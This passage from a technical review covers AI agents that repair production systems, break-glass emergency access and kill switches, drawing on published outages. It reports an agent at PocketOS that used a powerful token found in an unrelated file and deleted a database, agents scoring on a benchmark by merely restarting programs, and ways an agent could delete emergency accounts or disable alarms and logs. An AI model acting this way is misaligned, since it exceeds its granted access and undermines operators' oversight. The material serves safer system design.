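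An agent gains a lot from knowing which incidents a restart is likely to fix. Suppose that restarts work in 80% of incidents, and that the agent may cause harm in at most 10%. A successful restart has a reward of 1, a failed one causes harm and has a reward of −1, and calling a person has a reward of 0. An agent that always restarts causes harm in 20% of incidents, which breaks the limit. If it restarts in a random half and calls a person for the rest, it causes harm in 10% and earns an average reward of 0.3. If it can instead identify a half where restarts work 95% of the time, and restarts only in those, harm falls to 2.5% and the average reward rises to 0.45.

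A second check scores each proposed action on how far damage could spread, how hard the action is to reverse and how uncertain the prediction is. It rejects any action that exceeds the threshold on any of the three. In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard remedy was a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for difficulty of reversal, above the threshold of 0.55, so the check rejected it. The agent moved connections away from the service instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

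Dai and colleagues tested this on a practice train-booking system of 41 services, with 11 kinds of injected fault and 12 possible repairs. The agent learned from a simulated operator's logged decisions.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Failed or harmful repairs | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of repairs | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
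| Risk-limited agent | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The resolved incidents include those that a person fixed after the agent asked for help, and the first two methods never asked. A fairer comparison has every method call a person at a similar rate, about 34%. In that comparison, the risk-limited agent's rate of failed or harmful repairs was 11.4%, against 13.8% for the best alternative.

The agent exceeded the 10% limit in the main test. With a limit of 5%, the measured rate was 7.8%. The researchers acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee. The formula counts harm across all decisions, including those passed to a person. If the measured rate does the same, at least 11.2 of every 63.5 decisions the agent kept ended badly. That is about 18%, nearly the same as for the fixed list, so the agent would have done less harm mainly by acting less.

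The agent also asks for help less often when the on-call engineers are busy. It handed them 27.8% of decisions when their workload was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 2.8% when it was 0.8. This makes sense for many small, unrelated faults. In a large outage, however, everyone is busy because of the outage, so the agent would be acting alone at the worst time. The agent can choose to wait instead, which would be a better response to a busy team whenever a delay would do little harm.

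### Rehearsing a repair

An agent can also try a repair on a copy of the system first. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that does this with simple stand-ins for each service. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements, and GuardedAct simulates the next 60 seconds after the repair. It adds up the services that get noticeably slower or return more errors, giving more weight to those with more traffic. The result, B, is the estimated damage, which feeds into a score:

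rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the proposed repairs) × (1 − r)

The value r describes how easily people can reverse that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. GuardedAct carries out a repair by itself if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A restart with 40% of the largest estimated damage scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and goes ahead, while one with 50% scores 0.55 and needs approval.

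The formula has two weaknesses. It compares each repair only with the other proposals for the same incident, so if all of them are dangerous, the less dangerous ones can still pass. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, whatever damage the rehearsal predicts, so the gate never stops rollbacks and would not catch a mistake like Knight Capital's.

The tests used a practice social network and five kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. A language model acting directly restored the system in 64.0% of trials and damaged 25.6% of the healthy services. When the researchers restricted it to five types of action, without rehearsal, it restored the system in 78.0% of trials and damaged 14.2% of healthy services. The full system reached 87.4% and 5.2%, and passed 35% of actions to a person. More than half of the reduction in damage therefore came from the short list of permitted actions,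 which is much simpler to build than a copy of the system.

Rehearsal added about eight seconds to each repair. The average recovery took 61 seconds, which seems too short if a real engineer reviewed a third of the actions. Either the reviewers in the test answered almost at once or the average excluded their review time.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair can look safe in the copy but target the wrong service. The copy also needs a complete map of which services depend on which, and such a map is hard to keep current, as NATS found. A 60-second simulation would also miss slow failures, such as the one that OpenAI's DNS caches delayed.

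### Undoing a failed attempt

Chen and colleagues designed Stratus to try a repair on the live system and reverse it if it does not help. Before each attempt, Stratus records the current state and measures its severity:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × failed machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each item counts. Stratus then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if severity is no higher than before, and restores the recorded state if severity is higher or the system has crashed. In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while work moves off a machine, and ends at 9, so Stratus keeps the repair. In another, a faulty update raises severity from 15 to 30, and Stratus restores the earlier state, which brings severity back to 15.

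The rule applies only to the end of an attempt, so users are still affected while the severity score is 18 or 30 along the way. The score also reflects only what someone has arranged to measure, so deleting a table of old bookings might trigger no alert. Stratus partly deals with this by refusing any command it cannot reverse and by moving files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. The researchers admit that their rules may not catch every destructive command, and that perfect undo is difficult once a change has affected data or other organisations.

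Stratus with GPT-4o solved nine of 13 repair problems from a test called AIOpsLab, while the best of the other agents solved six. Stratus solved only two with a single attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Even with so few problems, this is strong evidence that changes left behind by failed repairs interfere with later ones. It also supports Hochstein's prediction that repeated attempts can make an incident harder to fix.

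The results on a second test, ITBench, are weaker evidence. Stratus solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight of them it only restarted failing programs. This worked because the injected fault did not come back after a restart, whereas a real configuration error would have. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Stratus, later designed SREGym to prevent this shortcut.

Stratus also needs a working control plane to undo anything, so, like the engineers, it would have been unable to undo changes while the control plane was down in OpenAI's December 2024 outage.

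### Separate roles for reading and acting

Most of an agent's work is investigation. In SREGym, agents ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first attempt at a repair. A system can therefore assign the investigation to an agent that cannot change anything. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among an Observer, which plans but cannot run commands, a Probe, which can only read, and an Executor, which can make changes from an approved list.

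With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed 58.1% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, compared with 43.0% for Stratus and 14.7% for a plain agent. AOI completed seven of the only 13 tasks that involve repairs. The higher overall figure in the paper's abstract, 66.3%, comes from another model and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On average, 38.6% of attempts succeeded, which is the more relevant number for a live system.

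Yang and colleagues credit AOI's results to its separation of roles. The comparison with Stratus does not establish this, because Stratus also keeps its diagnosis agents from changing anything, and AOI differs from it in other ways, such as how it summarises earlier findings. A plain agent with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed ten of the 13 repairs, more than AOI did with either of its models.

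The better argument for separate roles is that they limit what a confused agent can do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) goes further by using a planner that can express only seven types of action. A separate program checks each plan before anything runs, and the planner gets up to three attempts to correct a rejected plan. In *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a very small pilot on computer networks, agents that ran into faults gave up on the task and left neighbouring customers' networks alone. The separation between those networks limited the possible damage, regardless of how the agents gave their commands.

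The separation also has to cover passwords and access tokens. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so an agent that is only allowed to read can still do harm if it can read such files and send commands over the internet.

### Containing a mistake

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) assume in *AIR* that some mistakes will get through. Their system checks for damage after each step an agent takes. A rule names the tool that triggers the check, describes the damage to look for and gives instructions for dealing with it. If the agent finds that damage, it follows the instructions, ends its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

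The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on agents that wrote code, used a web browser or handled objects in a simulated home. None of these was an operations agent. In the simulated home, AIR detected all 143 incidents and dealt successfully with 134. It raised no false alarms in 50 safe tasks there, but tasks took about 44% longer.

For the agents that wrote code, only seven of the 25 kinds of incident could be repaired at all. AIR detected all eight cases in which an agent deleted sensitive files, but it could not restore the files. It is also slow compared with the damage it is meant to contain. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, while AIR's average check for these agents took about seven seconds and the response another ten, and the check began only after the command had finished.

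Stopping after a mistake is sensible for an agent browsing the web, but an operations agent might be halfway through reconfiguring a database, as GitHub's automation was when an engineer suspended it in 2012. The agent would need to return the system to a safe state before stopping, as Stratus is designed to do.

### An account from production

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), from Microsoft, is the most detailed account of agents repairing a large live system. It describes agents that diagnose and repair routers, switches and other equipment in a cloud network serving millions of customers. The system is not among the 22 in Zhao and colleagues' audit.

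It combines most of the safeguards above. One agent plans a repair, another carries it out and a third checks the result. Before each action, the system estimates which customers a failure would affect and whether spare equipment could take over, and it passes the action to a person if the risk is too high. It saves a device's configuration before changing it, and limits how often agents act and how many devices they change at once.

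Agents also have to earn their authority separately for each type of incident, so an agent that is good at restarting switches gets no extra freedom with routing. They begin by giving advice, then make changes that a person has approved, and later act alone with people reviewing the results. If they fail too often, the system automatically moves them back to an earlier stage.

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, in minutes, while people took hours. Fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, no unnecessary repair affected customers, and there were no critical incidents. Malik says the results came after "multiple months" but doesn't give the number of incidents.

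The number of repairs matters because even if n independent repairs cause no critical incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 such repairs, a rate of one critical incident in 100 would remain plausible. After 30,000, the upper limit would be about one in 10,000. Malik works for the company that runs the system, so others need the actual figures before they can rely on the claim.

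The 90% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Facebook's repair software, which used no language model, did better than that on rack switches in 2018. Agents would be more valuable on unfamiliar faults, but Malik writes that these still go to people.

### Repairing the system at the same time as a person

The test systems are small, and researchers choose the faults. Dai and colleagues used three machines and reset the system after every action, so no repair had to deal with the effects of an earlier one. A cluster that small would not have revealed OpenAI's problem, which grew with the size of the cluster. A test with one injected fault also has a known answer, whereas the AWS outage of October 2025 happened only because five mechanisms combined.

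None of the test descriptions mentions a person repairing the system while the agent works on it. The study of Nissist comes closest, because the agent left some actions to on-call engineers. But the agent handed those actions over, whereas Reddit's automation undid its engineers' work because both were changing the same system at once.

Stratus shows how this could happen with an agent. Its guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, and it enforces this with a lock. The lock controls Stratus's own agents and has no effect on an engineer typing commands. Suppose that both are changing the same Kubernetes record:

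| Minute | Engineer | Agent | Copies of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Records the current state and starts a repair | 3 |
| 1 | Adds three copies to handle the load | | 6 |
| 2 | | Finds that its repair failed and restores the recorded state | 3 |

The agent has removed the engineer's repair while following its safety rule exactly. The severity score can mislead it too. If the engineer's extra copies improve the service, the agent may attribute the improvement to its own useless change and keep that change. If something else gets worse in the meantime, the agent may undo a change that was helping.

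This example is inferred from the design, and no published test has confirmed it. The agent could avoid the first problem by checking whether someone else has since changed the record, just before it restores anything. If so, it should stop and ask. Malik's agents lock a device before changing it. This would also work if the engineers' own tools respected the lock, but the paper does not say whether they do.

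Researchers could test this without risking a live service. SREGym already injects disturbances on a schedule, so a script could act as the engineer by adding capacity or switching off an autoscaler partway through an incident. The score would then include how many of those changes were still in place at the end.

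## Does break-glass access work?

Break-glass access lets a few people bypass the usual permission checks in an emergency. An engineer might use it when their normal login has failed, or when an agent keeps undoing their repairs and they need a way in that the agent does not control. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* traces the name to fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass.

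Neither Facebook in October 2021 nor OpenAI in December 2024 had working emergency access. Google and Cloudflare have described how theirs performed, and hospitals have long experience of staff bypassing access rules.

### The parts of an emergency route

An emergency account has to work while the company's sign-in system is down. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens every internal tool. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, rules out emergency credentials that depend on single sign-on, unless the company can replace the single sign-on system with a version that depends on very little else. The credential might be a password on paper or a smart card, kept in a safe.

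Its lifetime is a hard choice. A stolen credential that expires within hours soon becomes useless to the thief, but one that expires during an outage locks the engineer out again. Suppose a company issues new credentials every R hours, each lasts L hours, and an outage stops renewals. If the outage begins just before a renewal, the engineer's credential has only L − R hours left. To outlast an outage of D hours, it needs:

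L ≥ R + D

A credential renewed daily would have to last at least 50 hours to survive an outage as long as the 26-hour one at Rogers.

The engineer also needs a network path to the machines. Joyner and colleagues suggest a dedicated connection with fixed access rules, because modern networks increasingly rely on software that may be down. Google keeps self-contained sets of essential services on racks around the world. In a global outage, engineers can repair whichever racks they can reach and restore other systems from there.

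Some of Google's emergency access works only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues admit in *Design for Least Privilege* that this reverses the company's usual policy, which gives nobody extra access for being inside a Google building. To talk to each other, the engineers also need a chat service that does not depend on the failed systems. Telephone conference lines are an old alternative, but many now run over the internet.

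Break-glass access skips the checks that would normally stop a bad command, so using it should trigger an alarm immediately, and someone should review what the engineer did.

### From failed login to revoked access

Suppose a faulty update breaks a company's sign-in system at 2 a.m. An emergency login might go like this:

1. The engineer on call can't log in and phones a colleague, who can't either. They agree that the sign-in system has failed.
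2. The engineer goes to a secure room, takes a smart card from the safe and connects through the separate network.
3. The login sets off an alarm. Someone from the security team phones the engineer, confirms who is using the card and records the reason.
4. The engineer removes the faulty update and also corrects the record of how the system should look.
5. Once normal logins work, the security team ends the emergency session and cancels the card. It also changes any other passwords the engineer used.
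6. The team puts a new card in the safe and tests it. Later that week, colleagues go through the engineer's commands.

In the fourth step, the engineer has to correct the record because an emergency login does not stop a reconciliation loop. Joyner and colleagues describe Google software that compares the files on every machine with their intended state and repairs any difference, including changes made outside the normal tools. This helps against intruders, but it could also undo an engineer's emergency fix.

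The fifth step follows advice from NHIMG, an industry site, to change related secrets after each use and decide whether to destroy or reissue the credential.

The final review is difficult if the engineer had a full command line, because the log may show only that a session began. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade a record of typed commands. They prefer narrow tools that log each action, such as installing a particular configuration, and they attach a ticket number so that software can check whether the action matched the stated reason.

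### Google's panic rooms

Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which engineers used the panic rooms, which had backup access to the live systems. An engineer sent a configuration change worldwide to the software that protects Google's services from abuse. Nearly all of Google's public-facing systems began to crash and restart repeatedly, and many internal tools stopped working. Some on-call engineers thought the company network had failed and went to the panic rooms. Others who were having trouble with their normal access joined them.

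Google says the backup tools worked well, although engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. But the engineer who had sent the change, rather than those in the panic rooms, seems to have ended the outage. That engineer happened to be following the company's chat channels, noticed many complaints about internal access and reversed the change within five minutes of sending it, without yet knowing that public services were down too. Google calls this luck because watching those channels was not part of the release process.

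The case is good evidence that engineers could reach live systems during a very large failure, but weaker evidence that they could have used that access to make repairs. Much of Google's troubleshooting software depended on the programs that were crashing, and the company wrote that a longer outage would have severely hindered its investigation.

A planned test at Google gives a more direct comparison of tested and untested recovery methods. To find hidden dependencies, engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred, and within minutes employees and outside users lost access to important systems. The engineers tried to reverse the permission change, but this failed, and they had never tested the procedure. They then restored access to the database's copies with a method they had tested before, while developers fixed the underlying software flaw. Everything was working again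 within an hour.

### The safe and the power drill

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an emergency credential that was much harder to use. On 27 September 2012, Google emailed thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on its commuter buses had changed. So many of them looked it up in an internal password manager that its main copy stopped responding. The load balancer then sent the requests to the second copy, which also failed. The password manager had never had an outage in its five years, and the engineer on call had no experience repairing it.

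Restarting the password manager required a smart card from a safe. Engineers in Australia could not open their safe because the combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there, but the card from it produced an error. The Australian team then spent an hour opening its safe with a power drill, and its cards produced the same error. After another hour, the engineers realised that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the password manager restarted.

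A list of what each repair tool needs would have exposed the problem with the combination, but not the one with the card reader, which an engineer could discover only by trying to restart the program. The drilling was unnecessary, since the Californian card would have worked the other way up. However, getting the same error from a second set of cards suggested that the cards weren't faulty.

Joyner and colleagues warn that an emergency tool can be useless to people under stress if it is too unlike the tools they use every day. For emergency software releases, they recommend running the normal release system faster, so that everyday work tests the emergency procedure. Emergency access can't follow this advice completely, because a route that shares everything with the normal route will fail whenever that route does. As a compromise, Google added an emergency mode to browser extensions that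 its engineers already used.

A break-glass route is much less likely to be broken when an engineer needs it if the team practises using it often. Suppose a route works for two years on average before something breaks it, and nobody notices until the next drill. With yearly drills, it stays broken for about six months each time, so an engineer who needs it has roughly a one in five chance of finding it broken. Monthly drills cut this to about one in fifty.

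A good drill also tests the alert that emergency access triggers. In one of Google's annual disaster exercises, engineers used their emergency credentials while the normal permission service was down. The security team watched for the alert and checked that the request behind it was genuine.

### Cloudflare's engineers

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that security controls kept the company's staff from tools they needed to repair outages in November and on 5 December 2025. Some internal systems were also unavailable because they depended on what had failed. Cloudflare had break-glass procedures at the time, but it took "too long" to resolve both outages.

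In May 2026, Cloudflare said the problem with those procedures was that only a handful of people could use them and they gave access to only some of the tools. The company protects its infrastructure with its own security products, so a network failure can also block the access needed to repair it. It reviewed the tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change live systems, then built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services.

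After exercises with small teams, Cloudflare ran a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. It did not publish how many gained access or how long it took. Still, far more people practised with the emergency tools than the old procedures had allowed to use them.

### When staff bypass the rules every day

Hospital software typically limits which records staff can open based on their role, but a patient may suddenly need help from someone whose role doesn't give them access to that patient's records. Røstad's 2009 thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass these controls in a crisis, when having the right information matters more than privacy.

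*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system and found that staff bypassed the rules too often and too widely for bypassing to count as an exception. The logs were so large, and staff gave so many preset or uninformative reasons for bypassing the rules, that nobody could feasibly check the logs for misuse.

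If the normal rules block work that clinicians do every day, they will use the exception every day, so frequent use does not mean that staff were snooping. Where staff had given useful reasons, Røstad and Edsberg could use them to work out how the normal rules should change. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude that if engineers repeatedly need emergency access for a task, the company should build a safer tool for it. Google's teams may review the past week's emergency logins in a meeting, where colleagues can recognise an unusual request and embarrassment discourages casual use.

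The 2006 hospital study is about people getting around a working access system. It is evidence that a convenient exception can become routine, and routine use makes the alarm and the review nearly worthless. The study does not cover whether an emergency account will open when the normal system is down.

### How many people should have access?

An emergency account is also valuable to an attacker. The US General Services Administration (2022) warns that criminals and malicious insiders are most likely to go after privileged accounts. Joyner and colleagues are especially wary of special accounts that the company's usual process for cancelling credentials does not cover. An attacker who steals one can keep using it after the company has cancelled all its other credentials.

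The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts*, an industry guide, recommends creating as few emergency accounts as possible, and only for essential systems. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. But Cloudflare found that giving access to only a handful of people was not enough.

Giving more people break-glass access makes it more likely that someone will answer the phone at night, but also that a credential will be stolen. In an invented example, each person answers 70% of the time, so at least one of two people answers 91% of the time, and at least one of four answers 99% of the time. If each person's credential has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, going from two people to four raises the chance of at least one theft that year from about 2% to about 4%.

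Requiring two people for each emergency login would make a single stolen credential useless, but with four people available, at least two would answer only 92% of the time. Barrett and colleagues add that a second person's approval helps only if that person feels able to refuse, even when a manager asks.

These figures assume that the credentials fail independently. Google had smart cards on two continents, but the combination to at least one safe was stored in the program that the cards were supposed to restart. A second account adds little if it depends on the same password store or network connection as the first.

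### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance focuses more on limiting and recording emergency access than on making sure it works. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a control for automatically managing temporary and emergency accounts. Automatic removal makes sense for accounts created during an incident, but an account kept for future emergencies needs an exemption, or the automation could delete it before anyone needs it.

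US health rules require a procedure for getting necessary patient information in an emergency. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-66 Rev 2 164.312(a)(2)(ii)*, NIST recommends meeting this requirement with time-limited break-glass accounts and full logging of their use.

The Ministry of Justice's process covers a different kind of emergency, such as when everyone who can grant access to a team's code is on leave. Staff must first try to reach the system's owners and their own managers, then explain the risk to the business and why the normal process won't work. The operations team checks this explanation with people who know the area and may ask someone who wrote from a personal email address to repeat the request from a work account.

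These checks make it harder for an impostor to get in, but they can take days, weeks or even months, which is far too slow for an outage. The ministry therefore encourages teams to agree in advance who can approve a request and how to verify it. Approval may already be in place for some emergencies.

Google gives more specific guidance on storage and testing. It asks for credentials that do not depend on normal sign-in, instructions that people can follow under pressure, and a maximum time between exercises. A team leader can excuse someone from the exercises if they regularly do equivalent work.

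### Keeping agents away from emergency credentials

An AI operations agent that can use an emergency credential can bypass the limits on its own account. It might find an emergency password in a shared folder, much as PocketOS's agent found a token, but it cannot take a smart card out of a safe.

The agent must not be able to change the emergency account either. Such an account looks like a mistake to a program that checks for security problems, because it is very powerful, has been unused for months, and is exempt from the usual rules. An agent cleaning up old accounts might well delete it first. Similarly, Microsoft's security job in February 2026 mistakenly removed anonymous access that some customers needed.

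An agent that can revoke access might mistake an engineer's emergency login for a break-in and cut the engineer off in the middle of a repair. The alarm should therefore go to a person, and the agent should be able to recommend ending the session but not end it itself. However, a real intruder would then keep access until that person responds.

These dangers are inferred from other failures, but they justify enforcing the separation with permissions rather than a written instruction, which Lemkin and Yue found was not enough. An agent that administers the company's sign-in system can give itself any access the system controls, so the emergency account has to be outside that system. The agent also must not be able to switch off the alarm, delete the log or close the separate network path.

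Barrett and colleagues propose a safeguard for ordinary automation in which machines accept a configuration file only if it carries a signature that the system delivering it cannot produce. A company could protect its list of emergency keys in the same way. An agent could then deliver a new list that people had signed, but it could not add itself or remove an engineer. This works only if the agent cannot switch off the signature check, so the agent should not have full control of the machines. Barrett and colleagues would instead give automation a narrow command that accepts a file, checks it and restarts the program.

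Software can still help keep the break-glass route working, and Cloudflare uses automation for this. An agent could check, without holding the credential, that the emergency login page responds or that a certificate has not expired, but people would still have to practise logging in.

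## Do kill switches work?

An engineer who gets into a system through an emergency route may have to stop automation that is still doing damage before starting repairs. A kill switch lets a person stop an automated system at once. Kill switches have helped end serious outages, but people usually need minutes to use them, and automation can do its worst damage in seconds. Stopping automation also leaves work unfinished, and at Cloudflare the kill switch triggered an outage.

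### Four ways to stop automation

People use the term for at least four different controls:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Block new actions | Commands the automation has not yet sent | Commands that other systems have already accepted, including queued jobs |
| End the running process | The program itself | Half-finished changes, old locks, scheduled jobs and any other programs it started |
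| Revoke credentials | Every action that needs those credentials, from any copy of the program | Sessions that stay valid until they expire, and any other credentials the program holds |
| Shut down the service | Nearly everything, including users' work | Empty caches, full queues and a rush of users when the service returns |

Suppose an AI agent is moving a database to a larger server. It stops the old database from accepting new data, copies the last changes across, points the applications at the new server and lets them write again. If an engineer kills the agent's process after the first step, customers can't save anything until somebody finishes or reverses the move. The engineer would do better to use a control that lets the agent reach a safe point before it stops, and to keep the kill switch for when the move itself is doing the damage.

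A reconciliation loop may also restart the process, as Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler, unless the engineer changes the record of what should run.

Revoking a program's credentials cuts off access even for copies the engineer doesn't know about. However, some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked, so a program with a one-hour token may keep working for up to an hour. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, so revoking the credentials for its assigned task would not have stopped it. If an agent uses its operator's credentials, revoking them locks out the operator too.

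If an agent seems to be doing harm, a sensible order is to block new actions first, since that is quick and easy to reverse, then revoke its credentials and cancel its queued jobs. Engineers can end the process last, after saving the agent's record of what it was doing. Without that record, they would have to work out which changes it had left half-finished.

### How much damage comes first?

Before a switch helps, a person has to notice the damage, decide to stop it and reach the control. The switch then needs time to take effect. If the damage happens at a steady rate:

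damage = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the switch + time for it to work)

The next table applies this to three earlier cases, showing the share of the damage a stop would have prevented if the damage had occurred at a steady rate.

| Case | How long the damage took | Stop after 10 seconds | Stop after 1 minute | Stop after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's servers | 16 seconds | 38% | 0% | 0% |
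| The developer's 48,218 files | 103 seconds | 90% | 42% | 0% |
| Knight Capital's trades | 45 minutes | Over 99% | 98% | 78% |

Ten seconds is an optimistic response time even for someone who is watching. One of Boeing's test pilots took longer to respond to a runaway stabiliser in a simulator. A minute is plausible for an engineer who is already at a desk with the right screen open, but one who is asleep when the alert arrives would probably need ten minutes or more.

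PocketOS does not fit the table because its agent did the damage with one command. A stop during the reported nine seconds would have saved the database only if it came before the agent sent that command.

The same arithmetic can set a speed limit for automation:

highest safe rate = acceptable loss ÷ response time

If Reddit could have coped with losing 20 servers, and its engineers needed ten minutes to respond, the autoscaler should have terminated no more than two servers a minute. With a response time of 40 minutes, the limit would have been one server every two minutes. A kill switch's usefulness depends on this limit, because the limit gives people time to reach the switch.

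A speed limit doesn't help against a single command that does irreversible harm, but a delay can. Railway, for example, holds deleted data for 48 hours. Where a delay isn't possible, the remaining options are to require approval beforehand or to withhold the permission.

A person with a kill switch can stop harm that builds up over minutes or hours, such as a run of bad trades or a faulty update spreading in stages. Only limits set in advance can stop a burst of harmful actions that lasts seconds, or a single irreversible command.

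### Google's red button

Google's cloud services had an outage on 12 June 2025 because of a failure in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May, engineers had added the check that later failed, along with what Google calls a "red-button" to turn it off. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on the outage.

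Google released the new code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed worldwide, and crashed again each time it restarted.

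| Time since the start | What Google's engineers had done |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Started investigating |
| 10 minutes | Found the cause and begun preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | Made the button ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | Finished rolling it out |

The diagnosis was quick, but preparing and distributing the switch, which Google had built two weeks earlier, took about 30 of the 40 minutes. The bad policy had spread in seconds. Having a switch is little evidence of how fast it works, so a team should time it from the decision to use it until it reaches the last affected machine.

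The button stopped the crashes, but in some of the larger regions, copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once as they restarted, and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to use exponential backoff with random waits. If 1,000 programs restart together, their first requests may all arrive in the first second, whereas a random wait of up to 100 seconds spreads them out to about ten a second.

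Full recovery in the us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The red button turned off a faulty check but did not affect how programs restarted, so engineers had to fix the overload separately. They limited how many copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases.

Other services took even longer to recover. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) preserves the updates Google posted during the outage. At 12:30 p.m., about an hour after the button had reached every region, Google announced that everywhere except us-central1 had fully recovered. A preliminary report the same night put that recovery at 12:48. Dataflow, a data-processing service, was working through its backlog until 5:10 p.m., and the last affected AI service recovered at 6:18 p.m.

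The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Even if these customers had kill switches for automation that was reacting badly to the failure, they had no signal that they should use them.

Without the button, engineers would have had to correct the code or remove the policy everywhere, which would probably have taken longer. Even so, Google's main lesson was to set limits in advance. It decided that changes to its most important programs should start switched off, and that engineers should turn them on gradually, beginning with internal projects. According to its report, this would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Google also decided that if one of these checks fails, Service Control should let requests through. That keeps services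 running but occasionally lets a customer exceed a limit.

### Cloudflare's killswitch

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused a 25-minute outage by using a kill switch on an internal tool for testing firewall rules (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, popular software for building websites, by gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could inspect. The testing tool could not handle the larger size. The engineers turned it off because nobody needed it just then and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

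They did this with a killswitch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules quickly. Staff had used it several times in earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which tells the firewall to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed with an error when it tried to process results that the skipped rule had never produced. The bug had been in the code for many years.

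The killswitch change went out at 08:47 UTC through a system that updates every Cloudflare server within seconds, and it had its full effect a minute later. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The failure affected customers on Cloudflare's older software who used its standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The newer software did not fail, because it is written in a programming language that prevents this type of error.

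Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses the killswitch under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". The heading is fair, but Cloudflare had ended earlier incidents with the same switch, so the outage doesn't show that kill switches are a bad idea. It shows that using a switch changes a live system, and that a switch can work every time for years on one kind of rule and then fail on another. A team that tests its switch should try it on every kind of thing it can turn off.

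The engineers also didn't need a tool as fast as a kill switch. A kill switch has to be fast because the thing it stops may be hurting customers, but the testing tool they were turning off was doing no harm. If they had first turned it off on 1% of servers and waited a few minutes, the error would have reached roughly 0.3% of Cloudflare's traffic. If they had been turning off a firewall rule that was wrongly blocking every customer, the same wait would have prolonged the outage on the other 99% of servers. It makes sense for a kill switch to have two speeds, with the slow one as the default.

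After its November outage, Cloudflare started work on gradual releases and health checks for changes like the one it made in December. It believed they would have reduced the damage in December, but it had not finished them by then.

### When the service needs its automation

Even when a kill switch works, stopping the automation can cause problems. AWS could leave its DNS automation off for days, but an online shop that stops its autoscaler at 6 a.m. may have too few servers by 9. A week without its repair software would have left Facebook with a very long queue of broken machines.

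Operators often have to decide before they know whether the automation is at fault. Let p be the probability that it is, H the harm it would do per minute if so, and C the cost per minute of stopping it. If stopping it ends the harm, stopping is worthwhile when:

p × H > C

Suppose a malfunctioning system would do £10,000 of harm a minute. If a narrow switch stops one function at a cost of £500 a minute, an operator should use it when the chance of a malfunction seems higher than 5%. If the only switch stops all the company's automation and costs £8,000 a minute, the operator should be more than 80% sure. Becoming that sure takes time, and any damage continues meanwhile. A company can therefore help the same operators decide faster by giving them narrower switches.

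Google's red button turned off only one check in Service Control. After the outage, the company froze all changes to Service Control, along with manual policy changes. A freeze like that causes little disruption on the first day, but the disruption grows as other teams wait for changes they need, including corrections.

Companies can lower C before an outage by practising without the automation to learn how long the service lasts and which jobs people have to take over. They can also set the threshold in advance, which Knight had not done. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes of trading.

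### What the law requires

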